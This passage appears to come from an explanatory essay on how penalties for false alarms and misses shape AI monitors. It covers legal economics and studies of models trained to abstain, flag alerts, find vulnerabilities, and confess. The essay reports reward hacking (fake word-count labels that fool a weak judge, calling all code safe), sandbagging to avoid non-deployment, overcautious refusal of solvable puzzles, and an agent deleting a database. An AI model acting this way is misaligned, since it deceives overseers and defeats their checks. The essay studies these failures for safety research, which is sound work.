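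Bebchuk and Chang (1994) study court error directly in *An Analysis of Fee-Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory*. Under the British rule, the loser of a lawsuit pays both sides' legal costs. If each side spends $20,000 and $100,000 is at stake, suing is profitable on average when the chance of winning is above about 29%. Some plaintiffs who deserve to lose will therefore sue in the hope of a mistake. If only $30,000 is at stake, the threshold rises to about 57%, so a plaintiff who narrowly deserves to win, with a chance just over 50%, will not sue.

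They propose that the penalty depend on how badly the plaintiff lost, as it does under Rule 11, a procedural rule that American courts use to sanction frivolous filings. Someone who loses by a wide margin is less likely to have believed in the case than someone who loses narrowly. Suppose that a court scores claims from 0 to 100 and that claims above 50 win. The score can be wrong by up to 20 points in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. If only plaintiffs who score below 30 pay a penalty, nobody whose claim deserves more than 50 will ever pay it, so the court can make the penalty very large without deterring good claims. A plaintiff whose claim deserves 35 has a 12.5% chance of winning and a 37.5% chance of a penalty.

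A developer could do something similar by having graders score the evidence for each flag and penalizing only flags that score far below the standard, which are roughly the meritless ones. A reasonable flag that proved wrong would receive no penalty, or only a small one for taking the reader's time. How well this protects good flags depends on how large the graders' errors can be. Graders who occasionally reject excellent evidence outright would still heavily penalize some good flags.

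Polinsky and Rubinfeld's result depends on plaintiffs knowing their chances of winning. A model that maximizes its expected reward weighs gains and losses as the plaintiffs in their analysis do, but it may not know how likely it is to be right. Some real plaintiffs don't know their chances either. *Modeling frivolous suits* observes that most economic work on frivolous suits concerns people who know their suit is frivolous, whereas many such suits come from people who never investigated their claim.

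A penalty for false alarms can give a reporter a reason to investigate. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a piece of code has a bug, and a reviewer could find out for certain by running a test. A correct flag earns 1 point and a miss loses nothing. With no penalty for false alarms, the reviewer earns an average of 0.3 points whether or not it runs the test, so it has no reason to run it. With a penalty of 0.2 points, flagging without the test earns an average of 0.16 points, while running the test first still earns 0.3, a gain of 0.14.

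The test's value to the reviewer reaches 0.3 points at a penalty of about 0.43, where flagging without testing earns nothing on average. Larger penalties don't make the test more valuable, because the reviewer can stay silent instead. If running the test takes more than 0.3 points off the reviewer's score, perhaps because the developer also deducts points for computing time, a heavy penalty leads the reviewer to stay silent without investigating.

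### Penalties for lying

A whistleblower who knows whether a company has broken the law may lie about it for a reward. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) models an employee who receives a reward if the court convicts the company and pays a sanction if the court acquits it. The employee reports if the odds of conviction are higher than the sanction divided by the reward.

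Suppose the court convicts 80% of guilty companies and 10% of innocent ones. The odds of conviction are then 4 to 1 for a true accusation and 1 to 9 for a false one. If the reward is $1 million, the sanction should be between about $111,000 and $4 million. With a smaller sanction, employees also accuse innocent companies, and with a larger one, nobody reports.

Silence and indiscriminate reporting both encourage fraud. If employees never report, a company that breaks the law faces no risk of conviction. If they always report, even a company that obeys the law faces a 10% chance of conviction. Obeying the law then lowers its risk by only 70 percentage points, compared with 80 if employees accused only the guilty.

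Doubling the reward doubles both limits on the sanction, so large rewards require heavy penalties for lying. Few employees could pay such fines, and Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that lying has to carry criminal penalties. The court's accuracy matters just as much. If it convicts 60% of guilty companies and 40% of innocent ones, the sanction for a $1 million reward has to be between about $667,000 and $1.5 million. A stricter standard of proof is no substitute for accuracy because it lowers the odds of conviction for true accusations as well as false ones, while greater accuracy raises the odds for true accusations and lowers them for false ones.

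In the basic model, a sanction equal to the reward always works if the court is wrong less than half the time about both guilty and innocent companies. If the company can retaliate by damaging the employee's career whether or not the accusation succeeds, the recommended reward is the sanction plus twice that damage. For example, with a $500,000 sanction and $200,000 in damage, the recommended reward is $900,000.

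A trained model has no career to damage, but human raters can put it in a similar position by marking it down for every refusal or warning, including the correct ones. The developer would then have to increase the reward for correct flags or, more simply, remove those ratings from the reward. The developer can also set a penalty of any size, because a model cannot go bankrupt.

The assumption that the reporter knows the truth is much less likely to hold. If the court convicts 80% of guilty companies and 10% of innocent ones, and the reward equals the sanction, an employee who is unsure should report only if the chance of guilt is above 57%. A model trained this way would not flag a 50% chance of a disaster. The rule separates honest reporters from liars, but it doesn't account for how much harm a miss would do.

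Another part of the model transfers better. Buccirossi and colleagues also consider a second trial, held only if the first ends in acquittal, to decide whether the employee fabricated the accusation. Suppose this second trial convicts 90% of liars and 5% of honest employees. For a $1 million reward, any sanction from about $123,000 to $80 million then deters false accusations without silencing true ones. With only one trial, the upper limit was $4 million, because an honest employee paid the sanction whenever the court wrongly acquitted the company.

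Graders can hold a similar second inquiry into a model's flag. Even if they can't agree on whether there is a bug, they can check whether the quoted line of code exists or whether the reported test gives the stated result. The fake debugging session sent to curl would have failed such a check. A heavy penalty for made-up evidence therefore seems much safer than an equally heavy one for being wrong.

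### Recipients who react too sharply

Retaliation also affects how the recipient of a report should respond. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) consider a recipient who relies on messages from a human monitor, such as an employee, to decide when to intervene against a misbehaving agent, such as a corrupt official. The agent can threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the recipient intervenes. If the recipient intervenes after every complaint and almost never otherwise, the agent can infer from an intervention that the monitor complained, so the threat keeps the monitor quiet. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this result "silent corruption" in their 2013 draft.

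They conclude that the recipient has to weaken the link between complaints and interventions. Suppose monitors have complained about 10% of sites. If an inspector visits all of those sites and 5% of the others, 69% of visits follow a complaint, and a manager who gets a visit can be fairly sure somebody complained. If the inspector instead visits 60% of the sites with complaints and 30% of the others, only 18% of visits follow a complaint. The monitor can then complain with less risk, but the inspector doesn't act on 40% of complaints.

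Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend first getting monitors to complain, then increasing enforcement without making each intervention reveal more about whether a monitor complained. For example, an inspector could start by visiting 10% of sites with complaints and 5% of sites without them, and later raise those rates to 60% and 30%. At both stages, a site with a complaint is twice as likely to get a visit.

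The result depends on the accused being able to hurt the reporter. An AI monitor can be hurt this way only if the people whose agents it blocks can influence its reward, for instance by clicking a "not useful" button that feeds into training. A developer can exclude those clicks from the reward, but a human employer can't similarly stop a grudge from affecting the reporter. Once the clicks no longer affect the reward, deliberately ignoring some of the monitor's flags would let real problems through without making the monitor more willing to report them.

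Silent corruption also makes it hard to interpret a fall in the number of reports. An inspector may receive no complaints because officials are honest or because monitors are afraid to report them. Similarly, if a model raises fewer flags after its developer introduces a penalty, it may have stopped raising false alarms or stopped reporting real problems. The developer has to check a sample of unflagged cases to find out which.

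## What happens when models are trained with different penalties

When researchers train a model on problems with known answers, they can tell whether a model that answers less often is avoiding mistakes or failing to answer problems it could solve. *Honesty over Accuracy* describes such an experiment, using a method called Reinforced Hesitation. The researchers trained six copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 80,000 logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model reads statements from five to seven inhabitants and has to work out which are knights. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points, where λ was 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 depending on the copy. By the threshold formula, a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1+λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91%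 for a penalty of 10 and 95% for a penalty of 20.

The experiment penalizes wrong answers rather than false alarms, and the analogy is weakest where it equates "I don't know" with a monitor's silence. Someone who reads "I don't know" can see that the question is still open, but a monitor's silence looks the same whether it found nothing or found something and didn't flag it.

### Wrong answers on puzzles and math problems

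With no penalty, the model answered nearly every puzzle and got about 15% of them wrong. With a penalty of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. The models trained with these penalties said "I don't know" to 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so they mostly declined to answer where they were likely to be wrong. A penalty of 10 brought wrong answers below 1%. With a penalty of 20, the model said "I don't know" to everything.

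Even at that penalty, a model could have scored better than it would by staying silent. The researchers also scored each copy under penalties it hadn't trained with, and the copy trained at 10 would have earned an average of 0.56 points per puzzle under a penalty of 20, compared with zero for a model that never answers. The collapse was therefore a failure of training, and the formula would not have predicted it.

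The copy with a penalty of 10 nearly ended up the same way. About a quarter of the way through training, its abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97%, then fell to 10% by the end. Anyone who had stopped training at the peak would have concluded that a penalty of 10 makes the model stop answering.

Both results probably arose because abstaining is the first way a heavily penalized model can raise its score. Under a penalty of 20, even the finished no-penalty copy would lose an average of 2.36 points per puzzle if it answered everything, so never answering scores higher. The training method samples eight answers to each puzzle and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. If all eight are "I don't know," they score the same and the model learns nothing from that puzzle. At 97% abstention, about one easy puzzle in five would still get at least one real attempt, assuming the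 attempts were spread evenly. That may have been enough for training to reinforce answering once the model's answers had become reliable. Raising the penalty gradually might keep a model from getting stuck on abstaining, but the experiment didn't test this.

The copy trained with a penalty of 10 also declined some puzzles that it should have answered. The paper lists five puzzles that this copy mostly declined but the no-penalty copy usually solved. Declining was correct for two of them, because the no-penalty copy's success rates of 86% and 88% were below the 91% threshold. The no-penalty copy solved the other three at least 98% of the time, but the penalized copy declined them in 69–78% of its attempts. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the point, so they don't show how common such overcaution was.

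Another test gives some idea of how much ability the copy with a penalty of 1 was leaving unused. The researchers repeated each puzzle, up to 64 times, whenever that copy said "I don't know." Its share of correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, compared with about 84% for the no-penalty copy on a single try. The penalized copy could evidently solve most of the puzzles it had declined, at least on some attempts.

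Some of the caution may have come from a limit on length. A model lost half as many points for exceeding 4,096 tokens (word fragments) as for a wrong answer, and at the start of training about 90% of its responses to hard puzzles exceeded that limit. Saying "I don't know" was a quick way to avoid this penalty. In 59% of the 44 abstentions the researchers examined, the model's reasoning mentioned time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long."

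The researchers repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems.

| Penalty (λ) | Intended threshold | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

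Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 gave by far the best tradeoff, reducing wrong answers by about 5 percentage points and correct ones by only about 1 point. Raising it from 5 to 10 reduced wrong answers by another 2.5 points but correct ones by 19, a loss of nearly eight correct answers for each error avoided. That is still a good trade if an error is ten times as bad as a correct answer is good. If the two matter equally, the copy trained with a penalty of 10 does worse than the copy trained with no penalty.

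Varying the penalty between 1 and 5 made little difference. The copy trained with a penalty of 2 slightly outperformed the one trained with a penalty of 5, even when both were scored with a penalty of 5. A developer probably doesn't need to know the ratio of harms very precisely in this range, but should be careful about setting the penalty far above 5.

Even in math, between 10% and 21% of the answers graded as wrong were correct and differed from the official answer only in notation, such as a fraction typeset differently. If training used the same strict matching, it penalized some correct answers too.

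Training a separate model for each penalty takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also trained one model with a penalty that varied from problem to problem and was stated in its instructions. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. It also did slightly worse than a model trained at the average penalty of 3.6. The model seems to have learned to ignore most of the variation in the penalty.

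Models without such training reacted even less to a stated penalty, and not only on math. Eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 1,273 medical exam questions with stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. None of them ever abstained, although they got 6% to 36% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model with a 6% error rate loses about 5 points per question on average. Some models did react on graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% with no stated penalty to 21% at a penalty of 100. All of these models are now at least a year old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

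### Misses and false alarms in ransomware detection

In *SA-DRL*, Ferdous, Islam and Islam (2026) tested penalties on actual flags. They trained small neural networks, much simpler than language models, to detect ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for unlocking them. Their data covered 1,000 ransomware programs and 1,000 harmless ones, each described by 103 measurements of its behavior when run. Each network learned from one of two rewards.

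| | Symmetric reward | Asymmetric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decision | +1 | +1 |
| Miss | −1 | −2 |
| False alarm | −1 | −0.5 |

The asymmetric reward effectively penalizes a miss twice as heavily as a false alarm, as Ferdous and colleagues point out, although the nominal penalty is four times as large. This is because a correct decision earns 1 point, so a miss scores 3 points less than a correct flag, and a false alarm scores 1.5 points less than correctly staying silent. The threshold for flagging therefore falls only from 50% to 33%.

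In the recommended configuration, the change cut misses from 14 to 8 per 1,000 ransomware programs and raised false alarms from 7 to 9 per 1,000 harmless programs. Other runs were less favorable. With a different random seed, which changes the network's starting point and the order of its training examples, the same method avoided 5 misses per 1,000 ransomware programs but added 11 false alarms per 1,000 harmless ones.

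Averaged over all four training algorithms and every setting, the miss rate fell from 3.0% to 2.2%, a reduction of about 26%. The paper's abstract gives 43% for this average too, but its table of averages doesn't support that. All four algorithms missed less ransomware under the asymmetric reward, so the direction of the effect is well supported, though its size varies.

The increase in false alarms also looks small partly because half of the test programs were ransomware. If only one program in a thousand were ransomware, then out of 100,000 programs, the recommended configuration would catch 0.6 more of the 100 ransomware programs and raise about 200 more false alarms, or 333 for each additional catch. Ferdous and colleagues cite an average recovery cost of $1.53 million for a ransomware attack. If every miss cost that much, the configuration would still be worthwhile as long as a false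 alarm cost less than about $4,600. A quick check by an analyst probably costs less than that, but 333 false alarms per additional catch would be too many for a monitor looking for minor bugs.

### A reward for closing security alerts

Some companies have more alerts than their staff can read, and might train a model to close the false ones. For such a model, silence means closing an alert, and a miss means closing an alert about a real attack. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this in a simulation of a large technology company's computer systems, which included 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembles them. The model reads an alert, up to 25 of the recorded events behind it, and background on the people or machines involved. It then calls the alert malicious, calls it benign, or asks for a human review. A benign verdict closes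 the alert if the model states a confidence of at least 0.7.

Canale first trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, on examples with the correct verdict (supervised training). Reinforcement learning followed, with this reward for the verdict:

| Verdict | Alert is a real attack | Alert is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Benign | −1 | +1 |

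(The model also gained or lost smaller amounts for the events it cited as evidence.) If the probability of an attack is $p$, closing the alert earns an average of $(1-p) - p = 1-2p$ points, and asking for review earns $0.5p$. Closing is therefore better than review when

$$1-2p > 0.5p, \quad \text{or} \quad p < 0.4$$

Calling the alert malicious earns $1.5p - 0.5$ on average, which beats review once $p$ is above 0.5. Review is the best choice only when $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.5. If an alert has a 35% chance of being a real attack, closing it without anyone looking earns the most on average, even though Canale calls closing an attack the most expensive error in security. The reward penalizes misses, but it gives the same credit for closing a false alarm as for identifying an attack.

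Canale left ten attack types out of the training data to see how the model would handle new kinds of attack. The test had 83 alerts about those ten types, 170 about types in the training data, and 159 false alarms.

| Training | Unseen attacks closed | Familiar attacks closed | False alarms closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 36% | 11% | 89% |
| Supervised, two passes | 13% | 2% | 89% |
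| One pass, then reinforcement (four runs) | 57–86% | 14–34% | 94–99% |
| The same, with five times the penalty for closing an attack (two runs) | 43–70% | 14–18% | 96% |

All six reinforcement runs closed more of both the unseen and the familiar attacks than the supervised model they started from. In the worst run, the model closed about 15 more false alarms and about 80 more attacks than before.

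Canale suggests that the model learned the incentive to close any alert with less than a 40% chance of being an attack, and that it gave unseen attacks especially low probabilities. He presents this as a hypothesis because he couldn't observe the probabilities. The supervised examples all stated a confidence of 0.9, so every trained model did the same for every alert. The incentive can't be the whole explanation, because closing 80 attacks to get rid of 15 false alarms loses points under the training reward. The model must also have become worse at telling which alerts were harmless, at least on these test cases.

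Most of the evidence for this result also comes from one type of attack, in which an employee uses emergency access when there is no emergency. It accounted for 56 of the 83 alerts about unseen attacks. When the training data included every attack type, reinforcement had the opposite effect, cutting the share of attacks closed from 27% to 16% in the one run Canale tried. He thinks the reward may pull models toward a particular rate of closing, whether they start above or below it.

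Raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5 should have lowered the threshold for closing from 40% to about 15%. The share of unseen attacks that the model closed fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose slightly, from 67% to 70%, in the other.

Part of the reason is that the training method, called GRPO, cancelled out much of the penalty. GRPO samples eight answers to each alert, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the spread of scores within the group. Suppose seven answers to an attack alert ask for review and one closes it. With a penalty of 1, the seven score 0.5 and the other scores −1. With a penalty of 5, the closing answer scores −5, but its distance from the average and the spread grow in the same proportion, so it ends up at −2.47 in both cases. The size of the penalty matters only when a group contains at least three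 different scores. Only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups in each run had any effect on training, because in the rest all eight answers got the same score.

*Honesty over Accuracy* used a variant of this method, Dr. GRPO, that doesn't divide by the spread. That may be one reason larger penalties had larger effects there. A developer who changes a penalty and sees no change in behavior should check whether the training method cancels out the new penalty before concluding that penalties don't affect the model.

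For this model, longer supervised training worked better than any of the reinforcement runs, including the one with a fivefold penalty. A second pass through the same examples cut the share of unseen attacks closed to 13% and left the share of false alarms closed at 89%. Canale recommends longer supervised training as the safer method, with the amount chosen by testing on separate data.

### What the grader checks in vulnerable code

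In security code review, a reward can go wrong even when it penalizes misses and false alarms equally. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, trained Qwen3-4B to find security vulnerabilities in programs written in C and C++. Their data consists of pairs, each with a piece of vulnerable code and the same code after its developers fixed it. They compared four rewards:

- The label reward gave 1 point for correctly calling the code vulnerable or safe and took away 1 point otherwise.
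- The type reward gave or took away a point depending on whether the model named the right category of vulnerability.
- The reasoning reward used a second language model as a judge, and gave a point only if the model had identified the actual cause.
- The specification reward gave partial credit for the category, the location and the explanation, using a checklist written for each piece of code.

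Under the type reward, the model learned to call nearly all code safe. Li and colleagues explain that naming the right category is much harder than recognizing safe code, so calling everything safe was an easy way to earn points.

The threshold formula shows how strong this incentive was. Suppose that a model which flags vulnerable code names the right category a fraction $q$ of the time, and that it loses a point for flagging safe code. If the probability of a vulnerability is $p$, flagging earns an average of $2pq - 1$ points and calling the code safe earns $1 - 2p$. Flagging is better only when

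$$p > \frac{1}{1+q}$$

The reward treated a correct warning with the wrong category as a false alarm, though it had no special penalty for false alarms. Under this reward, a model that always names the right category should flag code when it estimates the chance of a vulnerability at above 50%. In a sample of 400 answers, the untrained model correctly called 138 pieces of code vulnerable but named the right category for only 16 of them. This puts $q$, the share of correct warnings that name the right category, at about 12%, which raises the threshold to 90%.

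The label reward sets the threshold at 50%, but it also left the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning, because the model earned points for lucky guesses. Of the 138 correct labels in the sample, only about 15 came with the right explanation of what was wrong. The model had no good grounds for the other 123, but a label reward reinforces them just as strongly.

The two rewards that checked the model's reasoning did much better. The figures below compare the model before reinforcement learning, a model trained on the specification reward, and a model trained with MARCO, an earlier method that rewards correct labels. The false-alarm column counts only cases where the model reported the original vulnerability in code that no longer had it.

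| Training | Vulnerabilities found | False alarms on fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17% | 5% |
| MARCO (label reward) | 13% | 3% |
| Specification reward | 26% | 10% |

The specification reward made the model flag code more often, and its false alarms roughly doubled. Half the code in this test was vulnerable, but vulnerabilities are rare in ordinary code, where a false-alarm rate of 10% would matter far more. The real rate may also be higher, because Li and colleagues could not tell whether warnings about other vulnerabilities were correct and did not count them as false. Better grading taught the model to find more problems, but a developer would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept.

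Checking the reasoning also requires a capable judge. Li and colleagues checked three candidate judges by hand on 400 answers. GPT-4.1 mini wrongly accepted 59 of them, mostly because the answer named a plausible category and the judge didn't check the explanation closely. OpenAI's larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, made one mistake. A developer using GPT-4.1 mini would have kept rewarding many of the lucky guesses that the reasoning reward was supposed to exclude.

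### Confessions

The models in these experiments judged questions, programs or alerts that they had not produced themselves. A model that flags faults in its own work has an additional incentive to stay silent, because admitting a fault may lower its score for the work. For example, a model might earn 1 point for code that passes a set of tests by cheating. If it earned 0.5 points for admitting this but lost the original point, it would score higher by hiding the cheating.

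*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tries to remove this conflict. After the model answers, it writes a second response, called a *confession*, that lists what a good answer should have done, whether its answer did it, and any doubts or judgment calls. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the model's reward for the original answer. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line where people can collect a reward for turning themselves in and still keep what they gained from the offense.

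They expect honesty to be the easiest way to earn the second reward, even when the judge can be fooled. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. The model might also have a 50% chance of getting away with a false confession. But an honest confession is easy to write and check, because the model can point to the trick. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, they earn more reward on average than false ones.

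One experiment tested this by having a deliberately weak judge, one that was bad at counting, score both the model's answers and its confessions. The task was to write text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences that had some other number of words, and as training went on, the judge got worse at spotting failures in the answers. But even a weak judge could confirm a failure once the model had pointed it out, and the confessions kept getting more accurate until they were nearly always right.

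Barak and colleagues then compared the model's confessions before and after training, on tests of several kinds of misbehavior that the training hadn't covered. Training made the model much more likely to admit clearly that its misbehavior had caused it to fail an objective. Training changed little when the model hadn't misbehaved, because even the untrained model usually said correctly that it hadn't or didn't mention the matter. The additional admissions therefore don't seem to have come from a general habit of confessing.

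On a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly, however, clear admissions became less common after training. The model had read that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. Models are also less likely to confess when they failed out of genuine confusion, presumably because they don't know that anything went wrong, and removing the penalty for honesty can't change that.

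A confession may also leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about, because its format is rigid. It comes after the answer, so it can't stop an agent from deleting a database, though the owner may learn from it why the data was deleted.

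## Penalizing errors in training or adjusting the threshold afterwards

A developer who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm can penalize misses 99 times as heavily when training a monitor. Alternatively, the developer can train the monitor with equal penalties, so that it outputs its best estimate of the probability of a problem, and then flag everything above 1%. In theory, both methods flag the same cases. But Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found that training with equal penalties and adjusting the threshold afterwards worked better on medical images and photographs, even when they scored the results with the 99-to-1 ratio.

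### Learning and choosing

Their explanation is that a classifier has two tasks. One is learning to tell cases apart, for example by finding the patterns that distinguish an X-ray with pneumonia from one without. The other is choosing what to report, given what it has learned. Unequal penalties give the right guidance for choosing, because they make the classifier report pneumonia even when it is unlikely. But the same penalties also determine which patterns are worth learning, and there they can do harm. (A neural network need not work in two separate steps. Autor and colleagues only model it as if it did.)

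Lecture slides from MIT (2026) describe a human parallel, in which radiologists who diagnose disease more often also miss more cases. If radiologists differed only in how cautious they were, those who diagnosed more often would miss fewer, so some must be worse at reading the images. The slides attribute 78% of the variation in miss rates to skill.

The networks in these experiments trained on a logarithmic penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the truth. With equal weights, this rewards honest reports, as the Brier score does. If real problems count $w$ times as much as harmless cases, a model that believes the probability of a problem is $q$ does best to report

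$$p = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}$$

With $w=99$, a model that believes 50% should report 99%.

Suppose that half the commands in some group are harmful and that a monitor can't tell which. It could then learn a pattern that splits the group into commands with a 10% chance of being harmful and commands with a 90% chance. With equal weights, its reports would move from 50% to 10% and 90%, and its average penalty would fall from 0.693 to 0.325. With 99-to-1 weights, its reports would only move from 99% to 91.7% and 99.9%, so it gains much less from learning the pattern. The table compares this gain with the gain from a finer distinction among commands that are rarely harmful, using weights that average 1.

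| What the monitor learns | Gain with equal weights | Gain with 99-to-1 weights |
|---|---|---|
| To split a 50% group into 10% and 90% | 0.368 | 0.017 |
| To split a 1% group into 0.1% and 1.9% | 0.0050 | 0.0057 |

Multiplying both weights by the same number would increase the gains in the last column, but Autor and colleagues point out that developers would have to offset this by making each training step smaller. The ratios between the rows would stay the same. With equal weights, the gain from the broad distinction is about 74 times the gain from the fine one, but with 99-to-1 weights it is only three times as large.

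A developer who flags everything above 1% will flag both the 10% and the 90% commands, so telling them apart changes no decision. Only the fine distinction does, which seems to favor weighting. If training had enough data and always found the best possible model, weighted training could never do worse by its own measure. But training improves a network in small steps, and a network that has learned the broad distinction is probably better placed to learn the fine one. Autor and colleagues accept that weighting might give the best incentives where the early learning is very easy.

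### The image experiments

For the X-ray tests, Autor and colleagues used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labeled with one disease or "No Finding." For the photographs, they used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections with 10 and 100 classes. In most tests, one class had 99 times the weight of any other. In another, each class was weighted in inverse proportion to how common it was. They trained five networks with the weights and five without, then adjusted the unweighted networks' probabilities using the formula above, extended to many classes.

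The table gives the average weighted penalty, where lower is better, and a score for the final classifications, where higher is better.

| Class with extra weight | Penalty, weighted training | Penalty, adjusted afterwards | Reduction | Classification score, weighted / adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 0.292 / 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.333 / 0.333 |
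| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.597 / 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 0.355 / 0.363 |
| All, by rarity (X-rays) | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 0.125 / 0.130 |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.988 / 0.989 |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.960 / 0.969 |

In six of the seven tests, the worst network with an adjusted threshold had a lower penalty than the best one trained with weights. The exception was infiltration, the most common of the four diseases. The networks' random starting points therefore don't explain the gap, but five runs on the same images don't measure how it would vary with other data.

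The effect on classifications was much smaller, because correcting a probability changes a decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold. Adjusting afterwards cut the penalty for cats by 27% but raised the classification score by only 0.1%. The classification score for pneumonia rose by 5.8%, though the worst adjusted network only equaled the best weighted one.

Without the adjustment, the networks trained with equal weights did worse than those trained with 99-to-1 weights. Autor and colleagues use this to answer an objection from classical statistics, that equal weights did better with the adjustment because they give the most precise estimates when all the data are equally noisy. They argue that if this were the reason, equal weights should also do better without the adjustment. That answer isn't fully convincing, since a precise probability still leads to bad decisions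 if the threshold is wrong.

Part of the gap may come from relying on too few examples. Only about 190 of the training X-rays showed pneumonia, and 99-to-1 weights give them about 23% of the total weight. Cats make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 pictures but carry about 92% of the weight under the same scheme, so a network trained this way learns little from the other pictures. Either explanation favors adjusting the threshold after training.

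### A single yes-or-no flag

The gap is much smaller when a model only has to choose between two answers, as many monitors do. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, trained a similar network to say only whether an X-ray showed pneumonia. When they scored it with weights of 99 to 1, training with those same weights gave a penalty only about 0.4% higher than training with weights of 7 to 3. The overall pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.0014), but a difference this small would rarely matter in practice.

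Adjusting afterwards has also done well in other yes-or-no tasks. *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) compared the methods on nine real datasets. Accounting for the costs of errors when making the decision was generally more effective than accounting for them in training or at both stages. For a monitor, the main advantage of adjusting afterwards may be convenience, since an operator can vary the threshold from case to case without retraining.

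These studies mostly concern extra weight on misses, while a penalty for false alarms puts extra weight on harmless cases. The same formula applies to both. If harmless cases count 99 times as much as real problems, the formula turns an estimated 50% chance of a real problem into a report of 1%, and an estimated 90% chance into a report of 8%. The monitor's reports again vary too little to reward learning.

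But real problems are usually rare, which could make a heavy false-alarm penalty worse than the weighting in the X-ray tests. Those tests gave extra weight to rare diseases, which at least increased their influence on the network's training. If 1% of runs are rogue and harmless runs count 99 times as much, the rogue runs carry only 0.01% of the total weight. Autor and colleagues did not test this case.

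When a model is rewarded only for its decisions to flag, a high false-alarm penalty can remove its incentive to learn to distinguish cases better. Suppose that a correct flag earns 1 point, a miss loses nothing, and the model could learn to split cases with a 50% chance of being real into two equal groups, one with a 20% chance and one with an 80% chance. If a false alarm loses 1 point, learning this earns an average of 0.3 points per case, because the model can flag only the 80% group. If a false alarm loses 9 points, flagging is worthwhile only above a 90% chance, so the model flags nothing either way and gains nothing from learning the split. A model scored on the accuracy of its probabilities would benefit from learning it whatever threshold an operator later chose.

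A developer who already has a monitor trained with unequal weights doesn't need to retrain it to recover its probabilities. In *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) reverse the formula:

$$q = \frac{p}{p + w(1-p)}$$

With $w=99$, the correction turns a reported probability of 99% into 50%. On pneumonia X-rays, the corrected probabilities closely matched how often patients had the disease. The correction can undo the distortion in the monitor's reported probabilities, but it can't separate cases that the monitor never learned to tell apart.

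### The case for weighting in training

Weighting clearly helps when a model is too simple to fit its data. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of fitting a straight line to points that lie on a curve. The line has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. A company that checks every command an agent runs may want a very small, cheap monitor, which might also be too simple to fit its data.

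Large networks can often fit all their training examples, and the weights then have much less effect on what they learn. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting the two classes at ratios from 256-to-1 to 1-to-256. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data they had no clear effect on how often a network answered "dog." *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments and also found that the effect faded.

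The pneumonia networks that Autor and colleagues trained did best within their first ten passes through the data, so the weights could still have affected them. Limiting the size of the numbers inside a network also preserves some of the weights' effect. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) also reports that weights matter when training stops early or under such limits, but adds that their effect may not improve results on new data. A developer who relies on weighted training should therefore measure false alarms and misses on separate data at several points during training, since the effective threshold can drift.

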